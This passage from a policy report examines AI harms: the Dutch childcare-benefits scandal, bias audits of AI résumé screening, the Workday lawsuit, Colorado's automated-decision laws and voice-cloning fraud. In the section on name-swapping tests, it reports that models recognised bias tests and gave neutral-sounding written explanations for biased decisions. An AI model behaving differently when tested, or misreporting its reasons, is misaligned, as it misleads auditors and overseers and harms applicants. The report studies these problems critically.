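These fines were small for the harm involved. The first was about €63 for each recognised victim, compared with an average basic award of €40,400. A fine also has less force against a tax authority than against a company, since one part of the state is paying another. The privacy violations extended beyond childcare benefits. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025) concerns a different risk-analysis system at the tax authority. The government admits that this system did not meet the privacy rules in force when officials used it.

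Equality law also applied, but less directly, because the EU's Racial Equality Directive doesn't cover distinctions based on nationality itself. Parents could still argue that the citizenship input put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, but they lacked the figures to show it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, obtained such figures and concluded in 2022 that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin disproportionately often. After that, the tax authority had to disprove discrimination in individual complaints, but the evidence had come too late to prevent the losses.

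Poor enforcement therefore explains part of the failure, but not the recovery rules. For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the demands for full repayment. It changed its position only in October 2019, when it held that officials could take proportionality into account. Until then, a parent who appealed would probably have lost even if a data protection regulator had already forced the tax authority to fix the model.

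### Compensation

Most recognised victims have now received money, largely through a special scheme that politicians created after the scandal became public rather than through ordinary discrimination claims. The scheme's first check missed 14,805 parents whom officials recognised after a fuller review. Courts set deadlines for overdue decisions 17,937 times, and the compensation agency missed 79% of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

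The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), the foundation that handles many claims for further losses was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675. Some families have already spent their compensation, including the mother in the November case, who received almost €200,000 and had to use all of it to pay debts.

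### What would have helped

A compute threshold low enough to reach this model, at around 10^12 FLOP, would also have covered a great deal of routine statistics.

Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva explain in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* that Amnesty wanted a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scores used to look for suspected fraud. Such a ban would have removed the citizenship input without a long argument about whether it was justified. Proxies would be harder to police, because income, postcode and family size can all correlate with ethnicity, and some of them help determine how much benefit a family should get. Someone would have to compare the results for different groups and stop the system if they found an unjustified gap.

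The EU's high-risk rules would require some of this work. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The rules would very probably apply to the tax authority's model. The authority might have argued that the model only chose whom to check, but the exception for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, as this one did.

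The tax authority would have the usual duties on bias and record-keeping. As a public body, it would also have to register the system and assess its likely effects on fundamental rights before using it. If such an assessment had listed citizenship as an input, critics could have challenged its use in 2013. The officials who reviewed applications would need enough training and information to question a score, and parents could ask for an explanation of the system's role in any decision that seriously affected them.

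Because of the delay, these duties would not have applied to such a system until December 2027 at the earliest. They also depend heavily on the authority examining itself honestly, and this authority kept data for years after it should have deleted it. Each EU country decides whether it can fine its own public bodies under the Act, and how heavily.

The AI Act also does not change benefit law. Even if the model had met every requirement of the Act, officials following the old recovery rules could have demanded €12,000 from a parent who lacked receipts for €100.

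## Résumé screening and Colorado's attempt to regulate it

The Dutch scandal involved one public authority, whose records parliament and regulators could eventually examine. Thousands of private employers use software to sort job applications, and outsiders rarely see how it performs. Researchers have therefore tested similar models themselves, mostly by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the result changes.

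### Early evidence from small models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models built on Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Models of that size normally fall far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

All three are embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simulated screening had four steps:

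1. The researchers collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including designers, accountants and chief executives.
2. At the top of each résumé they put a first name that Americans associate with Black or White men or women. The surname was always Williams.
3. Each model converted the résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated how closely each résumé matched each job.
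4. They selected the top 10% of résumés for each job and checked whether every group appeared equally often.

For a résumé r and a job description d, both scaled to the same length, the match is

similarity = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

The name is a tiny part of the text, but a small change in similarity can move a résumé into or out of the top 10%.

Across more than three million comparisons, White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, losing to White men's names in all 27 tests.

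The result for race depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. With equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have favoured names more for being common than for being White. A model that penalises rare names would still put applicants with distinctively Black names at a disadvantage, because those names are also rarer among real job seekers.

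### Later audits

Tests of chatbot-style models gave different results. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. In an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

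*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model screened 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs, accepting or rejecting each applicant for a telephone interview. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Across one million applications from Black candidates, that gap would mean about 21,000 lost interviews. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

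None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that read Japanese résumés, even when the researchers told the models to ignore names and gender. American employment law also protects White and male applicants, so the later models' preferences are unlawful, as the earlier ones were.

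The newest audits mostly find little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias in four models, including with Indian surnames that indicate caste. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect on average scores or ranks in GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. But changing the demographic details altered the shortlist about as much as running the same model again, so random variation may be hiding some bias. That variation is also a problem in itself for applicants, because it can determine whether they get an interview.

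### Whether larger models are fairer

Gao and colleagues' results don't show a steady trend in bias as models grow. If bias did reliably fall with size, a law aimed at the largest models would leave out the most biased ones.

| Model | Parameters | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not published | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
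| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.67 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | No significant gap |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 1.04 points in favour of Black names |

The smaller Llama model has a much larger gap than the bigger one, but the two come from different versions, so size may not explain the difference. The biggest model in the table also has a larger gap than two of the smaller ones. The clearest change is between the 2023 model and all the later ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to correct bias first overshot and then moved closer to neutral.

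The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not separate the two Llama models, because both fall below it. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 6 × 10^24 for the larger.

### What name-swapping can show

If changing only the name on a résumé reliably changes the score, the name caused the difference. This is strong evidence about a particular model with a particular prompt, but much weaker evidence about real hiring, partly because real prompts contain more. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that looked fair in simple tests. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.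 Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't rule out such effects.

Removing names may not help either. Karvonen and Marks found that models also reacted to membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, but an employer who rents a chatbot usually can't make such edits because they require access to the model itself.

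Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe a request's purpose in their own words, the models identified obvious name-swapping tests as bias checks 89% of the time. The models ranked otherwise identical applications equally, but they also did so when only a hobby differed, so the ties are weak evidence of how they treat race. Better-disguised tests avoided most of this problem.

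Even a perfect name test would miss bias that doesn't depend on names. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts half of the other applicants. If 10% of men and 30% of women have a gap, the tool accepts 45% of men and 35% of women. Swapping John for Joan on a résumé wouldn't change the result, yet women's acceptance rate is 78% of men's, below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

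*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared rates in this way. Every general-purpose model fell below 80% for some combination of race and gender, while Match Score, a specialised hiring model, stayed at about 90% or higher. The study came from the team that built Match Score, so it was not an independent test, but its results suggest that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

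Checking whether a commercial product discriminates requires knowing the employer's settings, the real applicants and the outcomes. Names also indicate race and gender far better than age or disability, so the experiments above would be little help to older applicants, who have brought the most advanced part of the main American lawsuit over hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday didn't offer the jobs Mobley applied for, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue a software vendor.

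Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and, in many cases, employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, but she let him argue that it was an agent because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left only the claims of disparate impact. Disparate impact is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination and doesn't require intent.

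The ruling only let the case continue, but it matters for everyone who applies for jobs through the same software. If only employers could be liable, applicants might have to sue hundreds of companies separately over one product.

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally certified the age claim as a collective action, so that other applicants over 40 could learn of the case and join, and more than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

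In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which could include millions of applicants over six years, and asked the judge to end the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). If Workday wins, the 15,000 applicants would have to bring individual claims, and few could afford the statistical evidence that a disparate-impact case requires.

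Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says the case combines three different features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the features with different training data, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them. Workday adds that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

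The point about different features is serious, because a disparity at an employer using one feature doesn't prove anything about the others. The claim that employers make the decisions is less reassuring. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people choosing job candidates showed little racial bias on their own but largely copied the bias in recommendations from simulated AI systems.

Evidence about who was scored is missing, and people who applied through an employer's website can't easily know which feature, if any, ranked them. Workday and its customers hold the records.

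Ordinary discrimination law can therefore apply to a small screening model and perhaps to its vendor, and none of the rulings depended on training compute. But the case will be about four years old by the March hearing, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Applicants can also expect less help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's theory of vendor liability in 2024. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.

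### Colorado's duty of care

Lawsuits come after the harm, but Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies to look for discrimination beforehand. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, healthcare or public services. Developers of these systems and the companies using them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

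The act had no compute threshold, so a bank using a simple scoring model would have had the same basic duty as one using a frontier chatbot. Most companies using such systems would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment of each system's effects. They would also have had to tell the state attorney general if they discovered discrimination. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could have avoided some of these duties.

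Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but publicly objected, among other reservations, that it regulated results regardless of intent. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 after businesses complained that they couldn't prepare in time.

In a December 2025 executive order, Trump singled out Colorado's act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

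xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado in April 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. A replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was already close. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists its introduction on 1 May and Polis's signature on 14 May. The speed is a little misleading, because a task force that Polis had convened spent six months on the policy behind it, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The 2024 act never took effect.

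### What the replacement keeps and drops

The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps the focus on consequential decisions but removes the duty to prevent discrimination.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum model size | None | None |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes, for most companies using the system | No |
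| Notice that a company uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces these duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The new act covers technology that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, predictions or other output that materially influences a decision. This wording is broad enough to include even a simple logistic-regression tool, which might fall outside the EU's definition of AI.

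Suppose an employer in Denver uses that tool to reject an applicant in February 2027. The act would work roughly as follows:

1. The employer must already have posted a notice that it uses automated technology in hiring.
2. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played.
3. The applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
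4. The applicant can correct a false fact, such as a wrong graduation date, but has no right to correct the score itself.
5. The applicant can ask for a trained person with authority to change the decision to reconsider it.
6. If the employer ignores these duties, only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving the employer 60 days to put things right.

This would give applicants some of the information that is in dispute in the Workday case. Under the act, companies also can't use automation as an excuse for discrimination, and courts may hold developers as well as employers liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

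But nobody has to compare acceptance rates between groups. In the earlier example of a tool that rejects people with career gaps, the employer could explain every rejection accurately, and a human reviewer could confirm each one, without anyone noticing the effect on women.

The 2024 act focused on discriminatory outcomes, whereas most of the new duties concern notices, records and individual appeals. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) therefore seems too generous when it describes the change as a shift in focus from technology to real-world outcomes.

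### When the new act starts

Companies must comply with the act for decisions made from 1 January 2027. It is less clear whether anyone will enforce it immediately. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement remained suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, although xAI had challenged the earlier act. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the deadline. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day, but they apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers.

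The attorney general held a hearing on a draft of the detailed rules in October and must adopt them by 1 January. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. This focus is understandable for a new law, but biased screening is rarely intentional. The legislature assumed the work would need only 0.4 of a full-time post and set aside $46,190 for the first year.

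### The objections

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. He points out that the department hasn't published an estimate of what the rules will cost, and that a promise of lenient enforcement isn't binding. These are fair complaints. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, a tenth of them ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews will take 250 hours of skilled work. A large company can absorb this, but a small one might go back to reading fewer applications, which wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, want stronger rules.

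The cost of compliance is a better argument against the 2024 act's yearly assessments than against its basic aim. Legislators could have lowered that cost by exempting more small employers, or by asking vendors to test each product once on data pooled from their customers. Instead, the replacement law removed the duty to look for discrimination, even for large companies.

The claim that the 2024 act would force models to give false results has some substance. A company worried about liability for unequal outcomes might adjust scores until every group had the same acceptance rate, even if the original scores were accurate and relevant to the job. Disparate-impact law has always had this problem, and deals with it by letting employers defend practices that the job requires.

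The claim is wrong, though, about the bias in the name-swapping studies. A model that scores two résumés differently when only the name differs is making an error, and correcting it makes the output more accurate. The duty of care would have applied whichever group the error favoured. The act also cannot have caused the preference for Black and female candidates in recent models, because it never took effect and the preference had already appeared by 2024.

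Career gaps are a harder case. If they predict poor performance, ignoring them loses information, and whether the gain in equality justifies that loss is a matter of judgement. If they predict nothing, a rule that penalises them is unfair and useless. An employer can't tell which is true without checking, and the 2024 act would have given it a reason to check.

### How well use-based law fills the gap

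The catastrophe-focused rules leave out biased screening almost entirely, as their defenders accept. Most screening tools are too small to meet the thresholds. If a tool used a frontier model, only the EU's Code would apply, and only if the model's developer judged discrimination to be a systemic risk.

Federal discrimination law covered the employers throughout, and may cover vendors. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day, but a state audit in December 2025 found serious weaknesses in the city's enforcement.

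The people in the Workday case have no remedy so far. They may not deserve one, because the software may turn out to be lawful, and the latest audits make it plausible that some current tools treat names fairly. But the law meant to deal with the problem has failed by not providing an answer in nearly four years.

Heim and Koessler's proposal to leave hiring to use-based rules is still sensible. Colorado's legislators wrote such a rule without a compute threshold, but it was repealed, and rules of this kind can be much harder to keep than catastrophe laws. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very large developers, while Colorado's act would have bound employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state, many of which had reason to oppose it. They objected to its cost and content, and nothing suggests that a catastrophe law caused its repeal.

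The United States therefore has use-based law on hiring, but much of its enforcement starts with a complaint from someone who suspects discrimination. Colorado's notices should help more people notice possible discrimination, but they will still need figures that the new act doesn't require anyone to calculate in order to prove it.

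## Fraud with cloned voices

Colorado's legislators could impose duties on employers because employers are easy to identify and mostly try to obey the law. Neither is true of a criminal who clones someone's voice to steal money.

Voice-cloning software uses a short recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. It has legitimate uses, such as dubbing films and narrating audiobooks, but callers also use it to commit fraud by posing as someone the victim trusts, typically a relative in trouble or a manager who needs a payment made quickly. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer in Philadelphia, heard what he thought was his son crying on the phone. The caller described a car accident involving a pregnant woman and said he was in jail. Schildhorn was preparing to wire money to a supposed lawyer when his real son called, safe and free.

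Experience offers little protection against voice-cloning fraud. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate for the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, quotes a victim who had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years.

### The size of speech models

A voice-cloning model has to imitate speech, which takes far less computation than the broad abilities of a frontier model. F5-TTS, which researchers released openly in 2024, has about 336 million parameters. Its developers reported training it for 1.2 million steps, with about 307,000 frames (very short slices of audio) in each. If a frame counts like a token in a language model, the usual formula gives a rough estimate:

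6 × (3.36 × 10^8) × (1.2 × 10^6) × (3.07 × 10^5) ≈ 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This estimate is consistent with the hardware the developers used. They ran eight A100 chips for a little over a week, which at full speed would be about twice as much computation. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is roughly 13,500 times the estimate, and California's threshold is roughly 135,000 times the estimate.

Orpheus, an open speech model from 2025, is larger because its developers started from a Llama language model with 3.2 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Including that earlier training, Orpheus took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still about 1/58 of the EU threshold.

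### What a lower threshold would catch

To cover F5-TTS, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. That much computation costs roughly $500 at the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, so a single university department could exceed the threshold many times a year. The lower threshold would also cover Pythia-410M, a small language model that the non-profit EleutherAI made for researchers who study how such models learn. Pythia-410M has 410 million parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which also works out at 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so no compute threshold can separate it from F5-TTS.

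Nobody knows exactly how many models are above that level, but suppose 1,000 companies and research groups each train five a year, and 50 of those 5,000 models can clone voices. If each model requires ten hours of paperwork, developers will spend 50,000 hours on it, 49,500 of them on models that can't clone voices. Most users of the other 50 may be making audiobooks rather than committing fraud.

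Legislators could instead set a low compute threshold only for models trained mainly on recorded speech, as Biden's order did for biological data. This would exempt Pythia but still cover captioning and dictation software. A rule for products that imitate a particular person's voice would target this fraud more precisely and would not need a compute threshold.

### Reported losses

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 mentioned AI.

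| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to companies) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
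| Impersonating government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

These figures separate AI-assisted fraud from other fraud only loosely. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic. It probably includes people who lost money on fake "AI trading" schemes, even if the criminals used no AI. The breakdown by type of crime also accounts for only about $799 million of the $893 million. The label is new for 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

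Losses from cloned voices are even harder to isolate. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, the kind that nearly caught Schildhorn. The $30 million that businesses lost includes losses to both cloned managers and emails written by chatbots. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the complaints mentioning AI but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complainant.

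The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total (FTC, 2026). That figure includes impostors who used their own voices as well as those who used voice-cloning software, and it can't be added to the FBI's because some victims report to both agencies. Neither agency has full-year figures for 2026 yet.

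Commercial forecasts are much larger. Deloitte, which sells advice on preventing fraud, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. Total losses reported to the FBI, whether or not AI was involved, grew by 26% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would bring them to about $33 billion. Losses could therefore come fairly close to Deloitte's forecast even if AI contributed little.

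### How much AI adds

People committed this kind of fraud long before voice cloning, by roughly imitating a grandson's voice or blaming a bad phone line for not sounding like him. AI makes the imitation more convincing and makes written scam messages much cheaper to produce. Brookman cites an experiment in which freely available AI services cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

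Such a fall can make new frauds profitable. If one message in 10,000 brings in $3,000, each message is worth 30 cents on average, so a criminal would lose money at $4.60 a message but profit at 12 cents. Fraud need not rise 38-fold to match the fall in cost, because criminals still have to find people who will believe them and move the money past banks. The experiment measured the cost of messages, and the FBI's figures measure losses in complaints that mention AI. Neither measures how much would have been stolen without AI, so the increase due to AI is unknown.

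Language models wrote the cheap messages, and some of the models that criminals use are probably large. The FBI describes criminals using chat generators to write emails in an executive's style, scripts for romance scams and thousands of varied conversations with potential investors. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, most of the reported AI-related losses, though not all of it depends on chatbots because these scams also use fake videos and voices of celebrities. If better monitoring by frontier developers prevented half of those losses, victims would save $316 million a year, about 60 times the reported losses from distress scams.

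This is a good argument for adding fraud to the harms that frontier developers must guard against, since California's definition leaves out most of it. The savings would be smaller in practice because some criminals would switch to models they can run themselves.

### A theft from a British energy company

The best-known case dates from 2019, before any of the thresholds existed. Brookman recounts that the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary, believing he was speaking to his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller reproduced the boss's accent. The money soon moved on to Mexico and elsewhere. The insurer, Euler Hermes, reimbursed the company in full, and investigators had identified no suspects when the case became public that August. The evidence that software produced the voice comes mostly from the insurer.

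The four questions have fairly clear answers here:

1. **Size trigger:** not met. The software is unknown, but no AI model of any kind had reached 10^25 FLOP by 2019.
2. **Harm definition:** not met in California. The loss was about 1/4,000 of the $1 billion required, and a human was directing the fraud.
3. **Other law:** yes. Fraud by false representation carries up to ten years in prison in England and Wales.
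4. **Remedy:** the company recovered its money because it was insured, but apparently nobody was punished.

A family that wires its savings to a stranger rarely has such insurance. The criminal law is adequate on paper but of little use when nobody can find the caller. The remaining options are to make voice-cloning tools harder to misuse or to have someone else stop or refund the payment.

### Safeguards on cloning services

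In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio and easily succeeded with four of the services. According to Brookman, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had a legal right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder by requiring the customer to speak a set phrase. Four of the six, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

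The test covered only six companies, some of which may have changed their practices since, and it didn't measure how often criminals use their services. But it shows that a basic check of consent was commercially possible, because two companies already had one. Consumer Reports wants other companies to adopt such a check. It also recommends collecting credit-card details so that investigators can trace a recording to a customer, marking synthetic audio, and blocking phrases common in scams.

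Downloadable models limit what these measures can achieve. Two months after the test, Resemble AI itself released Chatterbox, an open model that can copy a voice from a short clip. Chatterbox marks its output as synthetic, but a company has little control over software on other people's computers. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to The Register that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it worth pressing American companies to do better. She seems right, because safeguards that stop only less skilled criminals still prevent some thefts.

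### American rules on calls and impersonation

American law on cloned voices mostly applies to the caller. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers usually need consent to use them. The ruling followed an automated call to New Hampshire voters that imitated Joe Biden's voice. A political consultant had commissioned the imitation, and a magician had made it with ElevenLabs' software. The commission fined the consultant $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. The case was unusually easy to investigate because the consultant admitted responsibility, whereas a fraudster abroad won't ask for consent or pay a fine.

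The FTC has a separate rule, in force since April 2024, against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* notes that it lets the agency seek civil penalties. Civil penalties have mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of recovering victims' money in many cases. The rule would cover a scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank official, but not one who poses as the victim's grandson.

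The FTC proposed closing this gap in 2024 by banning the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed making companies liable if they supplied goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation. The liability rule would have covered some cloning services regardless of the size of their models. But in December 2024 the agency announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with that rule "at this time". It kept the proposed ban and scheduled a hearing for January 2025.

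Technology groups had objected that supplier liability would force companies to police their customers and would discourage useful products. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban on impersonating individuals but disputed the agency's claim that the changes would add no compliance costs. The concern about cost was reasonable, since the phrase "reason to know" could worry the maker of almost any communication software. It is weaker for a service that mainly copies voices, where a consent check costs little.

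Brookman describes an older precedent for such a check, the FTC's successful case against Qchex, a company that let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that they controlled it. A service that copies any voice without checking the speaker's consent makes a similar mistake. The FTC had argued that existing law already prohibits supplying the means for deception, so in principle it could bring a case against such a service without a new rule.

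The FTC has since become less likely to hold companies liable for what customers do with their tools. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce unlimited fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company, but it set the order aside in December 2025. A senior FTC official said that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was inconsistent with the law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The decision concerned reviews rather than voices, and the agency still promises to pursue fraud, but voice-cloning companies now have less reason to fear liability for their customers' actions.

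The agency also has fewer people to pursue the fraudsters themselves. Brookman told the Senate that it had 1,221 staff for both consumer protection and competition, compared with 1,746 in 1979.

### Newer duties on toolmakers

Some newer laws do bind toolmakers, regardless of training compute. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes companies liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to reproduce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Most commercial providers could argue that their tools' primary purpose is authorised cloning.

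California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks in their output and offer a free tool for detecting that output. Its threshold is based on the number of users, and it applies to systems with more than a million a month. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of audio generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with no minimum number of users.

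Watermarks hidden in cloned audio help investigators and online platforms, but the person answering a scam call can't hear them. They would help during the call only if the telephone network or the phone checked for them.

Banks get a later chance to intervene. In one account that Brookman collected, a teller recognised the scam while the customer was still sure the caller had been her grandson. Britain gives banks a financial reason to do this. Since October 2024 they have generally had to refund consumers and very small businesses tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. American federal law generally protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but not against those a fraudster persuaded them to make. The British rule applies however the criminal deceived the victim, so nobody has to prove that a voice was synthetic.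 But it covers only payments within the United Kingdom, and would not have helped the energy company recover the $240,000 it sent to Hungary.

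## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces present harms

An earlier British government founded the state's AI research institute to study both catastrophe and present harms. In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias but would do more work on fraud. This change does not clearly support the displacement claim, that attention to catastrophe draws resources away from present harms, because fraud is as much a present harm as bias is.

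### The British institute's change of remit

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised research on every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute studies AI but can't regulate it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for its early tests:

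- abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological science;
- effects on society, including biased output and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- loss of human control.

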